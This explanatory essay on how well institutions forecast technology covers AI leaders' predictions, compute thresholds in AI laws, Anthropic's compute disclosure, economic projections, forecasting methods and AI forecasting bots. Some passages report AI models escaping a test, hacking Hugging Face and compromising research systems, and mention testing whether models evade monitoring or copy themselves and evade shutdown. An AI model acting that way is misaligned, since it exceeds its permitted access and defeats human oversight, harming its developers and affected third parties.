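A leader may announce an early date because they honestly overestimate progress or because they are exaggerating to please investors, and the date alone doesn't show which. METR's trial shows that honest error can be large, because the developers had no product to sell and the outside experts could earn money by being accurate. Still, early dates help AI companies raise funds and recruit researchers who want to be there when the predicted advances happen. They can also make governments take a company's policy advice more seriously. Redwood notes that Amodei had an incentive to imply both that his prediction had come true and that AI was progressing quickly.

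A company's spending is better evidence of what its leaders believe than their speeches are. When asked whether Google took AGI less seriously than its rivals, Pichai pointed out that its annual capital spending had risen from $30 billion to about $180 billion. That suggests Google's leaders expect rapid progress, though a company may also spend heavily because it is afraid of falling behind. Internal budgets and hiring plans would be better evidence still. If a company told investors that AI would soon do all its programming but planned to keep hiring engineers at the same rate for years, its forecast would look insincere.

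Leaders of AI companies sometimes make statements that seem to go against their commercial interest. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic had urged an industry-wide pause in June, while preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026). Companies give up little by making such appeals unless competitors agree, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, after its agents had compromised its research systems. This is stronger evidence of concern about the risks, because the pause used up time in a close race.

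How leaders respond to a missed forecast may be the most practical test of their honesty, because outsiders can observe it. Someone who was honestly mistaken should say so and change later forecasts. Redwood was less troubled by Amodei's aggressive prediction than by his failure to admit clearly that it had missed, and feared that Anthropic would be similarly slow to revise its expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027. In January 2026 Amodei also said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, a window that closes in January 2027.

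## How governments and regulators have judged AI

Governments seldom forecast AI with dates and probabilities, as survey panels do. But officials who write a report or law about AI have to take some view of how fast it will change, and a few have written that view down.

### The American report of 2016

The Obama administration set out its view in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The covering letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match broad human intelligence within twenty years. The committee agreed with what it described as the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

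The report had two main reasons for doubting that general AI was near. Decades of attempts to build it by extending narrow programs had made little headway, and earlier forecasts, such as Simon's chess prediction and the early promises of machine translation, had been far too optimistic. The report also warned against extrapolating from success at one task to broad ability. Yet it noted that progress since 2010 had surprised the experts. In a well-known image recognition contest, the best error rate had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%.

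The twenty years end in October 2036, so the prediction could still prove right, but part of the reasoning behind it was wrong. The committee described narrow AI as a set of separate problems, each needing its own methods, and thought generalising any one solution was infeasible. Within about five years, companies were selling single language models that could translate, summarise and write programs. Like Rutherford, the committee had judged the known approaches correctly but underestimated the possibility of others.

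It also concluded that worries about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that near-term policy should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified: the government should address existing security, privacy and safety risks and fund research on longer-term ones. If that was right, an error in the forecast would do little harm. The argument was reasonable in 2016, because officials had no advanced system to test. Unlike ALPAC and Lighthill, the committee also wanted more research in the field it doubted. MIRI, which had long warned about superintelligence, welcomed the result as "very promising" in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

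In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Bill Hibbard (2016) objected to a passage in the report comparing AI's promise with that of mobile computing. He suspected that the officials knew the comparison understated AI's impact and wanted to avoid alarming the public. If so, the report is weak evidence of what they believed, just as Rutherford's "moonshine" remark may be weak evidence of what he believed.

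### The European proposal of 2021

The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by intended purpose. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose, although OpenAI had announced GPT-3 ten months earlier. The Commission had tried to write a future-proof definition of AI, but it had prepared for new techniques that did known jobs, not for one model that did hundreds of them.

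EU member states began discussing general-purpose systems later in 2021. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, they agreed that the AI Act should cover these systems but left the details for later. The European Parliament proposed duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that the makers of such models should regulate themselves. In December, negotiators agreed on some duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The Act came into force in August 2024, and these duties began to apply a year later, more than four years after the original proposal.

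The Commission was lucky that ChatGPT appeared while the AI Act was still a draft. If the Act had passed in 2022, legislators would have had to reopen it.

### Why the laws count computing power

The negotiators needed a measurable way to decide which models carried systemic risk, so they chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10²⁵. American rules use 10²⁶. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, traces that figure to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it. The order used the number as a stopgap until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the number had spread.

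| Instrument | Threshold | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10²⁵ | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ | January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act (draft in the US House) | 10²⁶ | Not law |

Compute has practical advantages as a regulatory threshold. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before it exists, but a developer can calculate the compute in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the training time. If 10,000 chips each do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for 100 days, the total is about 8.6 × 10²⁵, just under the American threshold. Bigger training runs had also generally produced more capable models, and only rich companies could afford the biggest, so the threshold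 did not affect universities and start-ups. California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs officials reviewing the definition to prefer one that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

Lawmakers knew that a training-compute threshold was a crude measure. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks. Critics of an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, had warned that a fixed threshold could become obsolete and miss smaller models trained by more efficient methods (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, partly because smaller models might prove just as dangerous, but a year later he signed SB 53 with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 does require a yearly review of the definition,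 with the first due by 1 January 2027. In Europe, a developer can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and chips improve.

Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for either number and expects the American one to catch too many models. She cites a projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The critics of SB 1047 feared that it would catch too few. Both can be right because the laws have two aims. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow, but one meant to catch every model above some level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, three years later, which is below even the European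 threshold.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's training record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki for limits on AI development. Kaplan said that Anthropic used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026). California's law counts that stage too, so those models still fall outside it.

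SB 53's duties to publish safety assessments and report serious incidents apply only to models above the threshold, so a Claude model below it is exempt, however capable it is. The laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's post, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's lower threshold covers more models, but Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, so outsiders can't tell how many more.

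The statement covers only "most" models, so Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply to backslashN. The American laws may therefore cover Anthropic's strongest models but miss the ones just behind them. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their data. OpenAI has also improved a model without a bigger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes how OpenAI got a better model with less compute by putting its effort into the later stages of training, although Epoch AI expected later GPT models to use more.

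In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to toughen it. McCandlish argued that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had kept the incident outside the rules, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But the hack might have escaped the law at any threshold, because SB 53 counts an incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

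Since June, Anthropic has proposed a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for models from large developers. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November that such a threshold would burden smaller companies and was about 100 times below the compute of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A revenue test would address much of the first objection, and California already limits its heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kaplan's figures, published on 4 December, weaken the second objection.

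The measures proposed to replace compute also have problems. Pachocki suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan showed that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. A company barred from lowering its loss past a limit could still improve its models with more reinforcement learning. Anthropic would rather have independent evaluators test what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring. These tests are closer to what regulators care about, but they can be run only after the developer has built the model, a problem that using compute was meant to avoid.

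### Growth and jobs

Official economic projections also imply a judgement about AI, even when they don't mention it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared such projections with the forecasts of five groups: academic economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median member of every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Typical forecasts from government agencies and private firms were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

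The gap compounds, so that after ten years an economy is 22% larger if it grows at 2.0% a year and 28% larger if it grows at 2.5%. Respondents were forecasting growth from all causes, so the gap isn't purely a disagreement about AI. Some official baselines also aren't quite predictions, because they assume that current laws stay in place, much as the International Energy Agency's solar projections did.

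Karger and colleagues then asked the experts about a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the experts expected growth of around 4% a year, which would make the economy 48% larger after ten years. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or some ten million jobs, to AI. These are large changes, but the United States has had similar growth and participation rates before. The growth forecast is far below those of economists who think AI could make growth accelerate without limit.

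The experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they had different views of how soon it would arrive. Another year of benchmark results would therefore do little to resolve this disagreement. The scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it, so respondents could reasonably expect regulation and slow adoption to hold growth back, as they did with electric motors.

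Official estimates are sometimes among the higher ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI could add 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade in the most exposed economies, which would leave productivity about 4–14% higher. In a model from the Wharton business school, AI adds only 1.5% to American output by 2035.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead. It generally assumes that technology will change work gradually, as it has in the past, and adjusts its projections for occupations where its analysts expect AI to matter. For 2023–2033, it projected that employment of insurance claims adjusters would fall by about 4% and that of software developers would grow by about 18%.

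Evidence against gradual change is so far mixed. One study cited by Karger and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. A Danish study found a similar decline but could not link it to companies' use of AI. None of these projections has reached its end date, and the assumption of gradual change has a good historical record. But it will fail if AI spreads much faster than earlier technologies, and the bureau's method would give little warning of that.

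### How official positions moved in 2026

Early in Trump's second term, the American government worried about overregulation and opposed the states' attempts to regulate advanced models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine the strongest models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, called the result a licensing system in practice.

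These measures undercut the 2016 committee's claim that long-term fears should hardly affect policy. A chess program or a photo sorter would not need inspection a month before its release. However, the committee was writing about the near to medium term, and its advice may have been sound for several years.

Chinese officials also wrote about AI in stronger terms. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay has no legal force and may be partly addressed to foreign readers, so China's regulations will be better evidence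 of what its leaders expect.

### Waiting for evidence

A regulator may wait even if it thinks an accident could happen. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a $10 billion accident. The rule is worth having only if the accident is more than 10% likely, so a regulator who puts the chance at 8% can hold off. If the accident then happens, the forecast may still have been sound. So the European Commission's silence on general-purpose models in 2021 can't be scored as a forecast, but the US government's "very unlikely" judgment of 2016 can fairly be scored in 2036.

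Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call the problem an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act too early may entrench rules that don't work. New York and Illinois, for example, are about to enforce a compute threshold that the White House chose as a stopgap in 2023. Acting too late leaves people exposed to harm, and lawmaking is slow. The EU took more than four years to get from its proposal to working rules for general-purpose models. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 170-fold in that time.

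SB 53 is an attempt to learn more while waiting. Companies design and publish their own safety practices and report serious incidents, and the state checks their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. California has already decided that transparency isn't enough. The governor's 18 November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out next steps towards mandatory standards.

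But regulators who gather evidence still have to forecast where the danger will be in order to decide where to look. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it. Developers must report incidents involving models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and are encouraged to report the rest. If the first summary lists few incidents, officials won't know whether advanced AI was safe that year or whether the models that caused trouble were below the threshold and their incidents went unreported.

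## Which practices have been shown to reduce these errors

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, paid for a tournament in which university teams forecast world events. One team randomly assigned its volunteers to different methods and scored every forecast. Its results are the best evidence that people can learn to forecast better. But most questions were about politics and economics over the next few months, and a committee judging a technology over twenty years faces a harder problem. The evidence for other practices comes from company records, building projects and small trials. Several popular practices did little or nothing when researchers tested them.

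### Training, teams and picking the best forecasters

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. Volunteers needed a university degree and took about two hours of tests before starting. Some then received about 45 minutes of training, either in probability or in imagining a wider range of futures, and others received none. The probability training taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates, extend measured trends and watch for overconfidence. The team also randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to discuss the questions in a group of up to 25.

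The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, according to when people made the forecast. (Mellers and colleagues use a version of the score that is twice as large for yes/no questions, so these figures are half of theirs.)

| Second year | Question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained in probability | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
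| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained in probability | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

An untrained person working alone had an error score of 0.230 in the first week, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. In the middle two weeks, training cut the error of people working alone by 8%, working in a team cut it by 18%, and the two together cut it by 28%. Training was less reliable than teamwork. In the second year it made a significant difference only in the middle period, and in the first week trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones.

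People who could see others' forecasts did better than those who couldn't, and teams did better than both. Some theorists had expected teams to do harm, because errors cancel best when people work apart. Unlike ALPAC's members, the volunteers came from many fields, were taught how to criticise each other's reasoning, and could see their scores. These differences may explain why the result seems to conflict with the history of expert committees, whose members often confirmed each other's errors.

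At the end of the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, sixty people who became the first superforecasters, into five teams of twelve. If they had reached the top by luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but they beat every other group by a wide margin. The researchers didn't assign people to these teams at random or keep a comparable group of top performers working alone, so it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from choosing good people and how much from putting them together. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

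The effect of training in probability lasted throughout the four years. Trained people who worked alone had errors 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% smaller than untrained people in successive years. These figures include only people who answered more than thirty questions. Training may have affected who reached that number, since trained forecasters attempted fewer questions in the first year. In the fourth year, the organisers asked trained forecasters to tick which lessons they had used. Those who ticked "comparison classes", meaning similar past cases, were more accurate, but there was no such link for a module on political knowledge. This doesn't prove that using comparison classes improved accuracy, because better forecasters may have liked that lesson more. Taking part in an earlier year made no significant difference. Revising forecasts often was a better sign of accuracy.

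Forecasters with good habits can still do worse than others on a single question. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.655 scored by untrained people working alone.

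These results may not carry over to institutions. The participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge (Tetlock, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for much more than a year. The 2022 tournament on existential risks was closer to a test of technology forecasting. The superforecasters in it badly underestimated AI, and taking the median of their answers couldn't remove that error.

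### Feedback from real outcomes

Mellers and colleagues cite evidence of good calibration among weather forecasters predicting rain, expert bridge players estimating whether they will make a contract, and people betting on horses. All three groups repeatedly make the same kind of forecast and soon learn, without ambiguity, whether they were right.

Shell tried to create these conditions for its geologists, as J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker described in a 1992 article on overconfidence. When newly hired geologists gave wells a 40% chance of producing oil, only one or two in ten did. Shell then gave them files on past wells, asked for a probability for each, and told them what drilling had found. Afterwards, about four in ten of the wells they rated at 40% produced oil. This is a large improvement, but it is the company's own account, and there was no control group.

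Shell's method is more relevant to technology than the weather example because it used old cases whose outcomes were already known, so nobody had to wait for results. Someone who forecasts technology twenty years ahead learns very little from their own record. Suppose a forecaster claims 90% confidence but is right only 75% of the time. They have about a 24% chance of getting at least nine of ten forecasts right, and so looking well calibrated, but almost no chance of getting at least ninety of a hundred right. A weather forecaster collects a hundred outcomes in a few months, but few people ever make that many twenty-year forecasts.

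Calibration on one kind of question may not transfer to another. *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms* surveyed American meteorologists in early 2025 about how accurate weather forecasts will become, and how AI, funding and staffing will affect them. The paper relied on earlier evidence that meteorologists are well calibrated because they forecast regularly and get feedback. But that feedback is on weather predictions, and no meteorologist has had regular practice at predicting the future of meteorology, which is a technology forecast.

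### Methods tried on technology forecasts

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi procedure in the 1950s, partly for questions of this kind. Experts answer separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with reasons, and the experts may revise their own. After a few rounds, the coordinator takes the median. Anonymity stops a senior member from dominating, as one might in a committee.

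Rowe (2001) counted the studies that compared Delphi with other ways of combining opinions. Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in one. Against simple averages of estimates from people who never interacted, they won twelve, lost two and tied two. However, many experiments on Delphi used general-knowledge questions whose answers the organisers could check at once. RAND's 1964 study, whose forecasts did badly in Mullins's data, used Delphi on real technologies. It had no other panel for comparison, so it doesn't show that Delphi is worse than other ways of asking experts. But experts in a Delphi study learn only what their colleagues think between rounds, while Shell's geologists learned what had happened.

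Institutions often use such methods without checking them. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of how people forecast health technologies, found that consulting experts was the main method and often the only one. The review had not yet examined whether the predictions were accurate.

A more recent proposal is to brief experts on the policies, markets and public attitudes that decide how far a technology spreads. Engineers know the technology but tend to leave these out. In a pilot study, forecasters who received such briefings before making estimates gave wider ranges than those who had no help. This is a change in the right direction, since experts' ranges for technology costs have usually been too narrow. But widening any range makes it more likely to contain the truth, so a real test would have to compare the ranges with outcomes, which are years away.

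For costs, forecasters can also rely less on experts, since cost curves did better in the comparison by Meng and colleagues. Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, agree that models based on data have outperformed experts in the first comparisons but want larger tests. They also suggest that specialists, who are usually expected to promote their own technology, may instead dwell on the obstacles they know about and underestimate the combined effect of many small improvements. They propose showing experts how a cost could fall as production accumulates before asking for an estimate. Nobody has yet shown that this corrects the bias, and the graphical aid tested on ordinary Americans made no difference.

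In the most promising of these methods, from *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts rate a design's complexity instead of its future cost, because they can judge complexity reliably. But the researchers tested it on only three technologies, and only in retrospect, when they could already have known the answers.

Trancik and colleagues advise against making a quantitative forecast when the uncertainty is too great to support one. An investor can then spread money across all the options until more is known, a choice that ALPAC and Lighthill also had.

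### Starting from similar past cases

Reference class forecasting formalizes the lesson on comparison classes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, and Bent Flyvbjerg, an expert on large projects, turned it into a procedure. The forecaster collects similar finished projects, records how far each one missed its original estimate, and adjusts the new estimate based on those errors. The forecaster considers details of the new project only at the end, if at all.

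Flyvbjerg had good reason to distrust project details. In 2002 he and two colleagues published a study of the costs of 258 transport projects. On average, rail projects had cost 45% more than planned, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more, and these overruns had not shrunk in seventy years. If the errors had been honest and random, engineers should have learned from them, or at least overestimated costs about as often as they underestimated them.

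In 2004 the British Department for Transport published percentages to add to new cost estimates, based on this kind of record. Rail planners who would accept a 50% chance of overspending should add 40%, and those who wanted only a 20% chance should add 57%. An early use was on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The planners had a base cost of £255 million and had added about 25% for contingencies, giving £320 million. Reviewers who applied the department's percentages got £357 million for a 50% chance of overspending and £400 million for a 20% chance.

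It is harder to show that the procedure works. An overrun is the gap between the estimate and the final cost, so raising the estimate shrinks the overrun even if the railway costs the same. The higher estimate still helps a government decide whether the line is worth £400 million, but a larger budget may also encourage contractors to spend it. There has been no randomised trial, and changes in overruns over time also reflect changes in management and construction prices. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared reference class forecasting with standard project-management techniques on several dozen completed projects, mostly in construction, and found it the most accurate for both cost and duration. Because the projects were already finished, the forecasts could not have affected spending.

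All of this concerns things that engineers have built many times. A new railway can be compared with hundreds of others, but people agree much less about what belongs in the same class as a new technology.

### Prediction markets inside companies

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively think the event is about 30% likely. Companies have used such markets to find out what their employees know about products and deadlines without asking managers, who may have reasons to sound confident.

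Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed maker of basic materials. The markets' forecasts had an average squared error up to 25% lower than those of the companies' own experts. At Ford, for example, the comparison was with the company's official forecasts of weekly car sales. Economists had reason to expect worse results, because the markets were small and the prizes modest.

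The main fault was at Google, where traders were too optimistic about outcomes that were good for the company. In earlier work with Justin Wolfers, Cowgill and Zitzewitz had found that this optimism was greater among new employees and on days when Google's share price had risen. It shrank as experienced traders bet against it. An internal market can therefore help combine information scattered through a company, but if traders share a mood, the price will reflect it. Because the markets covered questions that closed within weeks or months, their success at Google is little evidence that employees could have forecast the threat from chatbots in 2020.

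### Practices with weak or null results

Many managers now hold a "premortem" before approving a project, in which the team imagines that the project has already failed and writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method. The evidence usually cited for it is a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which found that people who imagined an event as certain produced more reasons for it. The experiment didn't test whether the reasons were correct, although writers often cite it as showing that people identify the causes of future outcomes 30% better this way. In a later experiment by Klein and two colleagues, students who held a premortem lost more confidence in their plan than students who used other techniques. That is probably good if they were overconfident to begin with, but the researchers didn't check whether their plans or forecasts improved.

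Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate method called analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by Richards Heuer of the CIA. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, marks whether each item fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This should protect analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their first idea. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the method on working analysts. Those who had just learned it and used it on a probability problem were slightly less accurate than analysts from the same intake who used whatever approach they liked.

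The same researchers found that a little arithmetic helped far more than the method did. Analysts often gave probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. If an analyst gives three rival explanations 60%, 50% and 40%, for example, the total is 150%, and dividing each by 1.5 makes them 40%, 33% and 27%. The researchers used a more refined correction than this and then averaged the corrected answers, which reduced the error by 61%. An institution could do the same with its experts' forecasts without training anybody, although the correction can only fix inconsistency.

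Structured debate has also had disappointing results. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried that AI might cause a catastrophe for humanity by 2100 and 11 who doubted it. They spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for questions that would settle the matter. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, so the two estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150.

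This could be because the participants were stubborn, or because the groups disagreed little about what would happen by 2030, which left few early events that should change anyone's mind. Learning the answer to the best single question they found, whether an independent evaluator would find AI systems able to copy themselves and evade shutdown, would have closed only about 5% of the gap on average. Without shared outcomes to learn from, debate may be worth having to find out why people disagree, but it shouldn't count as a way to correct errors.

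### Getting an organisation to act on a forecast

These methods would have done little for Kodak, whose long-range forecasts were good. Research on organisations that know what is coming but fail to act is based mostly on case studies and is much weaker than the research on forecasting.

Clark Gilbert (2005) studied how American newspapers responded to the internet. Managers who saw it as a threat put money into it despite the usual reluctance to fund something that might hurt the main business. But the threat also made them more controlling and more attached to familiar routines, so they tended to build websites that reproduced the printed newspaper. Papers that gave the website to a separate unit, with advice from outsiders, were more likely to treat the internet as an opportunity and to try new kinds of content and advertising. Gilbert argues that a company should treat a new technology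 as a threat when it sets the budget and as an opportunity when it designs the product. The study covered only a handful of newspapers, and the industry went on to lose most of its advertising.

Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman (2004) studied 35 attempts to launch a breakthrough product in nine industries. More than 90% succeeded when the company put the new product in a separate unit whose head sat on the senior management team. About a quarter succeeded when the existing departments did the work. None succeeded when the company relied on teams that cut across departments or on teams outside the normal hierarchy without senior support.

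These percentages are probably too favorable. With only 35 attempts spread over four arrangements, one or two more failures would change a rate by several points or more. Managers also choose the arrangement, and they are more likely to give a project a separate unit and a place in senior management if it already looks promising. Companies also close failing units or absorb them into older departments, so people looking back may miss them or class them under another arrangement. Kodak had a digital division with its own head and still declined.

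A separate unit also does not remove the replacement effect, because the parent company still sets its budget. If Igami's estimate for disk drives applies elsewhere, reorganising staff would leave more than half of an incumbent's delay in place.

Institutions have been slow to adopt even methods backed by good evidence. Paal, in *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, found that individuals, teams and institutions rarely use the tournament methods when they make practical decisions. Philip Tetlock, who helped run the winning team, suggests one reason in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*. A phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance, so nobody can prove it wrong. Prominent forecasters gain little by replacing it with a number, because "the best they can do is tie". Fermi's "remote possibility" was also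 too vague to be proved wrong until Rabi asked him what he meant.

### AI systems as forecasters

An AI system doesn't sit on a committee or lose status when it is wrong, and it can answer thousands of questions for less than the cost of hiring a few superforecasters for a week. If it were accurate enough, institutions could use it as an outside check on their own experts. In 2024 the best systems were clearly worse than the best human forecasters. There has been a heated dispute since the summer of 2026 over whether they still are.

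Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the most careful direct comparison of professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs, or bots. Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them, and combines the answers on each side. To score a yes/no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. If the bots said 40% and the professionals 80%, the bots score −69. A score of zero means a draw.

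| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one per cent, far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished the summer ahead of every bot, down from nine in the spring.

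Through mid-2025 the bots showed no sign of catching up in these results, and their two worst seasons were the most recent. Over the next year, nearly the whole gap disappeared. Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), noting that the models could now solve important open problems in mathematics. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has some stake in the answer. People who had extended the trend on another test did better. They had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026).

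That other test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Some of its questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16. None of these values is strong evidence of a difference, but they don't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

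Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized the announcement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it had a commercial reason to object, but some of its points are good. The superforecasters had answered once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to revise. The institute compared new AI systems with an estimate of how those forecasters would have done on later questions, and conceded that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. The tournament evidence suggests that teams who keep revising would have scored considerably better.

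Good Judgment also suspected the systems of copying market prices. In an earlier ForecastBench test, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that repeats the market price will be about as accurate as the market, but an institution could look up that price for free. Good Judgment cited a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market by relying heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters had beaten the market on the same kind of decision.

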